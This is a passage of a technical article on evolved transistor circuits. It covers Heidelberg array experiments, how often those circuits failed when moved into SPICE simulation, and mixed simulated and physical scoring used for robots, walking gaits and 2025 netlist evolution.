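In the doctoral thesis *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, Trefzer (2006) repeated the comparison with 50 runs for each of six gates (the earlier five and XNOR) and 50 for the comparator. Trefzer simulated the best Turtle circuit from each run twice, once in a steady state and once following the output over time. Later experiments evolved oscillators and operational amplifiers (which amplify the difference between two voltages) with a version of the algorithm that scored several properties separately.

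| Turtle circuits | Runs | Result in SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR and XOR gates, 2004 | 30 each | About 30% did not work at all |
| Comparator, 2004 | 30 | Two did not work at all |
| Six logic gates, 2006 | 50 each | About 50 to 70% failed |
| Comparator, 2006 | 50 | About half failed in a steady state, and about three quarters over time |
| Oscillator, 2006 | 100, of which 6 succeeded on the chip | None worked |
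| Amplifier, N-type inputs, 2006 | 50 | 10 met the mark, against 32 on the chip |
| Amplifier, P-type inputs, 2006 | 50 | 11 met the mark, against 14 on the chip |

For the amplifiers, the mark was to come within 10 percent of a simple human design on at least six of 12 measures.

The higher failure rates of 2006 do not necessarily mean that the algorithm had got worse. "Failed" is a broader description than "did not work at all", and the 2006 simulations used more detailed transistor models. The later circuits also had to respond faster during evolution, in just over one microsecond instead of four or five.

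Some of the 2006 gates never worked well on the chip. Nearly all the NAND and NOR runs ended with an error below 700 millivolts, but only about two thirds of the AND and OR runs did. For XOR and XNOR, it was perhaps as few as two in 50. By that measure, up to about 130 of the 300 gates were already poor on the chip. Trefzer gave no error limit for failure in simulation, so some of the 50 to 70 percent counted as failures may never have evolved into working gates.

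#### Why circuits without loose ends still failed

The Turtle algorithm checks that every terminal has a connection, but not that anything sets the terminal's voltage. It can join the gates of two transistors to each other and to nothing else, which leaves both floating. The best NOR gate in the thesis contained such a pair. The circuit worked on the chip, where leakage set the voltage of the floating gates, but failed in a simulation with plain transistors and no switch resistances.

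Trefzer suspected that a different fault was the main cause. Evolution often wired the two inputs together without passing either through a transistor. If one input is at 5 volts and the other at 0, and each reaches the meeting point through one 330-ohm switch, the voltage there is 2.5 volts. If the high input has to pass through two switches, the voltage drops to

5 × 330 / (330 + 660) ≈ 1.7 volts

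A circuit evolved only on a chip can use the array's wiring as a set of resistors. One such circuit behaved roughly like a comparator on the chip and in a simulation that included the switch resistances, but it was only an inverter with plain transistors.

These circuits would also be awkward to use. In the first case, the high input has to supply 5 / 660 amps, or about 7.6 milliamps, while the inputs differ. For the amplifiers, Trefzer therefore fixed both inputs to transistor gates, much as JPL did for its later logic gates. This prevented evolution from mixing the inputs, but the number of amplifiers with N-type inputs that met the target still fell from 32 on the chip to 10 in simulation.

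#### Other chips and other technologies

Circuits transferred much more easily to other copies of the array. Trefzer loaded the best gates from both algorithms onto two more chips, and they performed equally well on all three. The comparators had additional errors of about 150 to 250 millivolts on the other chips, probably because their scores depend on the exact voltage at which they switch. In the summary, Trefzer describes the comparators as performing equally well too, although an increase of that size alone would exceed the 140-millivolt limit from 2002.

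JPL had argued that circuits that agree with SPICE are more likely to work on other chips. These gate experiments had no failures to transfer between chips that a SPICE score could have prevented. Circuits from the older algorithm, even with floating terminals, worked on other chips as well as the Turtle circuits did.

The thesis also describes the Turtle circuits as transferable to "other technologies". Trefzer explained that this primarily meant other copies of the array or a SPICE simulator. The gate and comparator simulations used models of the 0.6-micrometre process in which the array was made, so they don't show how the circuits would behave in a different fabrication process.

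Most of the successes in SPICE also depended on including the array's switch resistances. Without them, the best NAND, AND and OR gates still worked, but the best NOR, XOR and XNOR gates and the best comparator did not. A manufacturer could not copy only the transistors of those four circuits onto a permanent chip and expect them to work.

### The "about half" figure

*Evolutionary Design of Transistor Level Digital Circuits using Discrete Simulation* (Mrazek and Vasicek, 2015) cites Trefzer's thesis for the finding that about 50 percent of the evolved circuits failed in simulation. Trefzer's summary gives that figure for the best Turtle circuit from each run for the six gates and the comparator, 350 circuits in all. The figure does not cover the older algorithm's circuits, the oscillators or the amplifiers.

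Trefzer's more detailed results put the failure rate at the low end. If 50 to 70 percent of the 300 gates and half of the 50 comparators failed, the total is 175 to 235 circuits, or 50 to 67 percent. Counting the comparators that failed only in the simulation over time would raise it slightly.

Mrazek and Vasicek (2017), in *Parallel Optimization of Transistor Level Circuits using Cartesian Genetic Programming*, repeated the figure but wrote that the simulations were for "various technologies", which Trefzer's gate and comparator tests do not support. They also appear to blame the failures on a rough approximation of transistor behaviour in the scoring, but Trefzer scored these circuits on real transistors. In their earlier paper, they had made the same criticism of Žaloudek and Sekanina's fast simulator, to which it does apply.

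The Heidelberg group overstated its results in the other direction. *A Modular Framework for the Evolution of Circuits on Configurable Transistor Array*, by Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues, says that circuits made with the Turtle algorithm "work in simulation as well as on hardware substrates", but the thesis shows that only some of them did.

### Restricting the circuits or changing the score

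The Turtle algorithm rules out a fault before any circuit is tested, so it adds no simulations, but its designers have to know about the fault first. They excluded loose ends, and the evolved circuits had joined gates and mixed inputs instead. Scoring a circuit in a second setting can penalize any fault that spoils the circuit there, including one nobody has thought of.

A restriction can also exclude useful circuits or make them harder to reach. About half of the older algorithm's comparator runs ended with an error below 700 millivolts on the chip, compared with a quarter of the Turtle runs.

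The two remedies work well together. Mixed scoring would be impractical on the Heidelberg array if a single simulation could take a day. But Trefzer used Turtle circuits and a simplified model of the array to evolve comparators entirely in SPICE. Each run scored about a million circuits in 1,380 minutes, or roughly 12 a second, compared with 200 minutes for a run on the chip.

These times allow a rough comparison with combined evaluation, which the group did not try. Suppose an engineer evolves comparators on the chip, simulates only the final circuits and discards the failures. If half work in a steady-state simulation, each success takes two runs on average, or 400 minutes. If the circuits must also work over time and a quarter do, each success takes four runs, or 800 minutes. A single run of combined evaluation would take about 1,580 minutes with the tests run one after another, so discarding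 failures would be faster even if combined evaluation always succeeded.

The result changes if a circuit must score similarly on the chip and in both simulations. Trefzer found at least four such comparators among the 50. At that rate, each success takes up to 2,500 minutes, and combined evaluation could be faster if it succeeded more than about 63 percent of the time.

Another option is to restrict the circuits and evolve them only in simulation. Trefzer reported that "generally all" the circuits evolved in the SPICE model performed similarly on the chip, but gave no count, and the experiment covered 30 runs on one task. JPL had much less success with its simulated circuits in 1999, perhaps partly because some of them had floating gates.

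### Why these rates cannot supply JPL's baseline

The Heidelberg experiments differ from JPL's in ways that could change the failure rate a great deal, so the Heidelberg figure may not be a good substitute for the missing comparison for JPL's AND gates. If the failure rate of one half did apply to them, JPL's ten successful runs would be very unlikely to be luck.

JPL's runs scored at most 900 circuits, while Trefzer's gate runs scored about 500,000. A longer search has more chances to find exploits, so chip-only runs as short as JPL's might have failed less often. The Heidelberg searches also had far more freedom, with 49 cells and adjustable transistor sizes compared with JPL's single cell.

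The AND gate may be easier to transfer than the average Heidelberg circuit. The best AND gates did well in SPICE in both 2004 and 2006, and the overall figure includes XOR and XNOR gates that were poor to begin with. JPL also held each high input for 5 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than the time Trefzer's gates had to settle. A gate that responds too slowly to pass at Heidelberg could therefore pass at JPL, where a slowly leaking charge would be more likely to show up.

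The simulations differed as well. JPL's model included the leakage through open switches, while Trefzer's netlists included only the resistance of closed ones.

Finally, JPL judged by eye whether two responses were similar. Suppose an AND gate's output is perfect except that it reaches 4 volts instead of 5 when both inputs are high, as they are at a quarter of the test points. Its root-mean-square error is √(1/4 × 1²), or 0.5 volts. That is more than three times the 2002 Heidelberg limit, but the trace would still look like that of a working AND gate.

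## Later experiments that mixed simulated and physical tests

The Heidelberg failure rates are a poor substitute for the baseline that JPL's AND-gate experiment lacked. A repeat of the experiment in which another group tested every final circuit would be more useful. A few searches for "mixtrinsic" found none, but one could have been published under another name.

### Later uses of the word

Whitley and colleagues list "mixtrinsic" as a category beside "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" and credit the term to the JPL paper, but they scored all their own circuits on an FPGA. Gordon and Bentley, in *Evolving Hardware*, describe the common distinction as between extrinsic and intrinsic evolution.

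Loading one circuit onto Whitley's FPGAs for a physical test took about 3.5 seconds, so in a run of 50 circuits for 100 generations, loading alone took almost five hours. Simulating some candidates might save time, but an accurate model would be hard to find. When the team loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four FPGAs of the same type, its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz. A model that predicts a single frequency could match at most one of the chips exactly.

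Tawdross (2007) used "mixtrinsic" in a different sense in *Bio-Inspired Circuit Sizing and Trimming Methods for Dynamically Reconfigurable Sensor Electronics*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Kaiserslautern. The thesis proposes "mixtrinsic multi-objective optimization" for tuning the amplifiers and other circuits that connect sensors to computers. Such a circuit has to meet many specifications at once, and some are hard to measure. For example, measuring an amplifier's response across frequencies is slow at low frequencies and needs expensive instruments at high ones. Tawdross's program simulates or estimates the specifications that are hard to measure, and measures those most sensitive to deviations in the hardware.

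JPL tested the same behaviour in simulation and on a chip, while Tawdross either simulated or measured each specification. If a program simulates an amplifier's bandwidth and measures only its offset voltage, an overestimate of the bandwidth will go undetected. Tawdross reduced this risk by allowing only standard circuit layouts, whose behaviour engineers can predict, and reported that the methods in the thesis met industrial specifications with a low-cost measuring setup. That result suggests tuning can be made cheaper, but it doesn't show whether scoring a circuit both ways makes it portable. Both methods fit the definition that Mobility Engineering printed in 2002, which requires only that a method include intrinsic and extrinsic elements.

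### A real circuit steering a simulated robot

*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020) described tests that each combined physical hardware with simulation. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson and Phil Husbands of the University of Sussex, evolved circuits on a real Heidelberg array to steer a small wheeled robot. They simulated the robot and its arena during evolution.

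At each time step, the simulator calculated what the robot's sensors would detect and sent the values to the chip as voltages. It then read two output voltages from the chip, one for each wheel, and moved the simulated robot accordingly. An output of 0 volts meant full speed forward, and 5 volts meant full speed backward. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. Each trial produced a single score, so there were no separate simulated and physical scores to average.

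Simulating the robot saved a lot of time. Evolving a circuit to avoid obstacles took 261 generations on average, with 30 candidates per generation and six trials per candidate. Each trial lasted up to 200 simulated seconds. Running all these trials on a single real robot could have taken up to 109 days.

The team made the task harder in stages, starting each stage with circuits from the one before. All ten runs succeeded at every stage. For each task, the team then tested one controller ten times on the real robot:

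| Task | Average generations in this stage | Fitness on the real robot, as a share of simulated fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 261 | 95.1% |
| Find a coloured target in an empty arena | 1,228 | 96.3% |
| Find the target among obstacles that often hid it | 5,590 | 93.1% |

These percentages come from three controllers and 30 physical trials. Garvie and colleagues reported that the other successful controllers also transferred well, but gave no figures for them.

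The team had also corrected the simulator by hand after first moving controllers to the real robot. The front proximity sensor had given extremely low readings, the camera image had arrived 600 milliseconds late, and the wheels had not turned at low motor settings. The team added all three faults to the simulator and used the new version for the reported experiments. The paper does not give the transfer rate before these corrections, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the high rates reported.

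The circuit ran on the same chip throughout. The robot trials show that a controller could transfer from a simulated arena to a real one, but not that it would work in SPICE or on another chip.

### Moving a controller to the other half of the chip

Garvie and colleagues had only one array, so they tested whether the circuits were portable by moving them within it. They first evolved obstacle avoiders in the top half of the chip, then loaded them into the bottom half. In all ten runs, the controller worked in the top half and failed in the bottom. In another ten runs, the program chose a half at random for each trial during evolution. All ten resulting controllers worked in both halves.

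If the change in scoring had made no difference, all ten failures would have fallen in the first group by chance only once in about 185,000 experiments. This is much stronger evidence than JPL's AND gates provided, because Garvie and colleagues reported how often circuits failed without the second test. However, both tests were physical, so the result supports scoring in two settings in general rather than mixing simulation with measurement. The final check also used the same two halves that were used for scoring. They expected the method to work between chips too, but had no second chip to try it on.

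The failures are surprising because Trefzer's logic gates worked equally well on three copies of the array. The difference may lie in the task, since a gate's output only has to be clearly high or low, while a controller's output voltage sets the speed of a wheel. An error of 0.2 volts changes that speed by 1.6 on a scale from −20 to 20, and if the error affects only one wheel, the robot turns.

#### A rule between the average and the minimum

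The team's scoring formula also avoids a weakness of JPL's simple average. It ranks a candidate's N trial scores from best to worst and gives more weight to the worse ones:

F = [2 / (N(N + 1))] × Σ i·fᵢ

where f₁ is the best score and f_N the worst. With two scores, the better one gets a weight of 1/3 and the worse one 2/3.

In the earlier comparison of mixing rules, made-up circuit A scored 1.0 in simulation and 0.5 on the chip. Under this formula, A and its mirror image both get 0.67. Circuit B, which scored 0.7 in both tests, gets 0.70 and ranks above them. No weighted average of the simulation and chip scores could rank B above both. The formula also increases a circuit's fitness when only its better score improves, which the minimum does not. For example, if a circuit scores 0.6 and 0.2, raising the 0.6 to 0.9 increases its fitness from 0.33 to 0.43.

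The random choice of halves resembles complementary evaluation. Under JPL's rule, however, each copy of an exploit had its own random draw, so one copy could avoid the test that the others failed. Garvie and colleagues gave every candidate in a generation the same random conditions, apparently including the same sequence of halves. If each half was equally likely, all six trials would use the same half in only one generation in 32. In the other 31, every copy of a circuit that worked in only one half would also be tested in the other.

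#### Exploits that a second physical test can miss

The team ran into leftover charge again when it evolved circuits to distinguish the spoken words "charge" and "move". In early runs, the fitness of the whole population sometimes dropped suddenly. Some circuits had been scoring better after repeated tests, probably because charge built up on the chip, and their scores fell when a new candidate discharged it. Loading random circuits between tests solved the problem.

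Other exploits depend on the circuit's surroundings. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator on a board of transistors and switches in 2002. Their scoring rewarded any output that looked stable for 2 milliseconds, and evolution produced a radio receiver that picked up a signal from its environment. Two chips on the same bench might both receive such a signal, so testing on both could miss the exploit. The circuit would probably fail in a SPICE simulation, because the netlist contains no outside signal. This is a reason to include a simulator even when several chips are available.

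### Predicting where the simulator is wrong

Testing every candidate physically is practical on a chip that can measure a hundred circuits a second, but much harder with a walking robot. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe the "transferability approach", which uses about ten physical trials in an entire run to learn which simulated results to trust.

Their robot had four legs and eight motors. Two numbers controlled its gait, and a gait's fitness was the distance the robot walked in 10 seconds. When the team evolved gaits only in simulation, the best ones covered 1,294 millimetres on average in the simulator but 411 millimetres on the real robot.

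The team had only two numbers to vary, so it could map almost the whole problem. It tried 5,500 gaits on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one. Yet many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the robot. The simulator was accurate for some gaits, and the team wanted to keep evolution among those gaits.

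The method works as follows:

1. The program simulates all 40 candidates in each generation. It records each gait's fitness and three features of the simulated behaviour: the distance walked, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading.
2. Every 20 generations, it runs one candidate on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the others.
3. It compares the real path with the simulated path. A large difference means that the simulator is unreliable for that gait.
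4. It estimates the difference for untested gaits from the tested ones, giving more weight to those with similar simulated behaviour.
5. It selects for high simulated fitness and a small estimated difference, as two separate objectives.

A made-up case shows how step 4 works. Suppose the simulator's error was 2 for one tested gait and 10 for another, and a new gait is at a distance of 1 from the first and 2 from the second. With weights that fall with the square of the distance, the estimate is

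(2 × 1 + 10 × 1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 3.6

which is closer to the error of the more similar gait.

A run of 200 generations therefore uses 8,000 simulations and about ten physical trials. If complementary evaluation sent only one candidate in 800 to the robot, a gait that exploited the simulator would almost never be tested physically, so the physical trials would hardly affect selection. In the transferability approach, each physical trial also changes the estimates for similar gaits that never run on the robot.

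Mouret and colleagues predict the simulator's error rather than real fitness because a program would have to learn much of the physics of a walking robot to predict its fitness from a few trials. It may need only a simple rule to recognise an untrustworthy simulation, such as rejecting gaits in which the robot jumps unrealistically high. For circuits, a useful predictor of error might be the number of transistor gates with no closed connection, since these were a likely cause of JPL's early failures.

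#### What the physical trials achieved

The transferability approach produced the gaits that walked furthest on the real robot, and those gaits covered similar distances in simulation and on the robot. The team compared it with evolving directly on the robot using 20 trials, evolving only in simulation, improving a simulated gait through ten steps of local search on the robot, and learning to predict real fitness. The team ran each method at least ten times, and the advantage was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.006).

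The best possible gait in either setting covered about 1,500 millimetres, but the method did not find it. It gave up some performance for predictability. The team acknowledged that the task was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. Ten trials may be far too few to learn where a simulator fails on circuits with dozens or thousands of switches.

The team obtained similar results in a second experiment, in which a robot had to navigate a T-shaped maze. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used the approach to find many walking gaits in one run. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues applied it to a humanoid robot in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*.

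### How a separate objective differs from an average

Treating the simulation and chip scores as separate objectives prevents a gain in simulation from making up for a loss on the chip, as it can when the two scores are averaged. One candidate counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. Candidates that no other candidate beats are kept, and the engineer chooses among them at the end.

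The table shows both methods applied to made-up circuits. "Agreement" is 1 minus the gap between the two scores. This assumes the program could estimate agreement perfectly.

| Illustrative circuit | f_sim | f_chip | Average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: better in simulation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| B: the same in both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| C: works only in simulation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
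| D: fails in both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The average puts A first. If the objectives are simulated fitness and agreement, A beats C because it has the same simulated fitness and better agreement. B beats D because it has the same agreement and better simulated fitness. Neither A nor B beats the other, so both survive. Mouret and colleagues finish by setting a minimum level of transferability and choosing the fittest candidate above it. With a minimum of 0.9, they would choose B.

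The drawback is that a circuit can score well on agreement by failing predictably. If B had not yet evolved, D would survive alongside A, because no other circuit would match D's agreement score. The search can therefore keep working on useless circuits that selection by average score would discard.

Mouret and colleagues compared the robot's whole path in the two settings, as well as the distance it covered. The equivalent for a circuit would be a point-by-point comparison of output traces, which JPL did not report for its AND gates. Two circuits can have the same fitness but different outputs, and this comparison would show the difference.

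None of the methods they compared averaged simulated and real scores, so their experiment does not show that separate objectives work better than an average. The advantage could have come mainly from learning the simulator's errors. Saving physical trials would have helped JPL little, since a chip test was often faster than a simulation. On the Heidelberg array, where simulating a large circuit could take a day, the idea might work in reverse, using a few simulations to predict which chip-tested circuits would also work in SPICE.

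### Circuits evolved in 2025

Researchers still evolve circuits entirely in simulation. *SpiceMixer* (Uhlich, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a genetic algorithm that works directly on netlists. It combines lines from two good netlists, mixes a good netlist with a random one, or merges two components into one. SPICE scores every candidate using models of SkyWater's 130-nanometre manufacturing process. The team did not report making or measuring any circuits, so its results are purely extrinsic.

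The algorithm found a working two-input NAND gate in 28 of 33 runs, compared with two of 48 for the team's earlier method, which was based on evolution strategies. It also evolved a circuit that identified the species of iris flowers from four measurements, with 89 percent accuracy on flowers held back for testing. Accuracy fell to about 70 percent when the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 200 millivolts to the inputs. The noise test measured the effect of imprecise inputs, but not the effect of errors in the transistor models.

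Uhlich and colleagues also checked for a problem that JPL had found in its NAND gates. They wanted to evolve a static latch, a memory circuit that holds its value for as long as it has power. Each test during evolution lasted 16 nanoseconds, so a circuit could pass by storing charge that later leaks away. They tested the final circuits again for 1.6 milliseconds, 100,000 times as long. Three of the four runs had produced circuits with perfect scores on the short test. Two of those circuits also passed the long test, and the third missed a perfect score by less than 0.0001.

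Adding a physical test would be difficult because SpiceMixer, like JPL's later method, does not limit the wiring to what a reconfigurable chip can provide. Engineers could manufacture a small sample of SpiceMixer's circuits, compare each with its simulation, and use the differences to estimate which other designs to trust, as Mouret and colleagues did with gaits. Uhlich and colleagues say they plan instead to remove redundant components, improve the genetic operations and evolve more kinds of analog machine-learning circuits.
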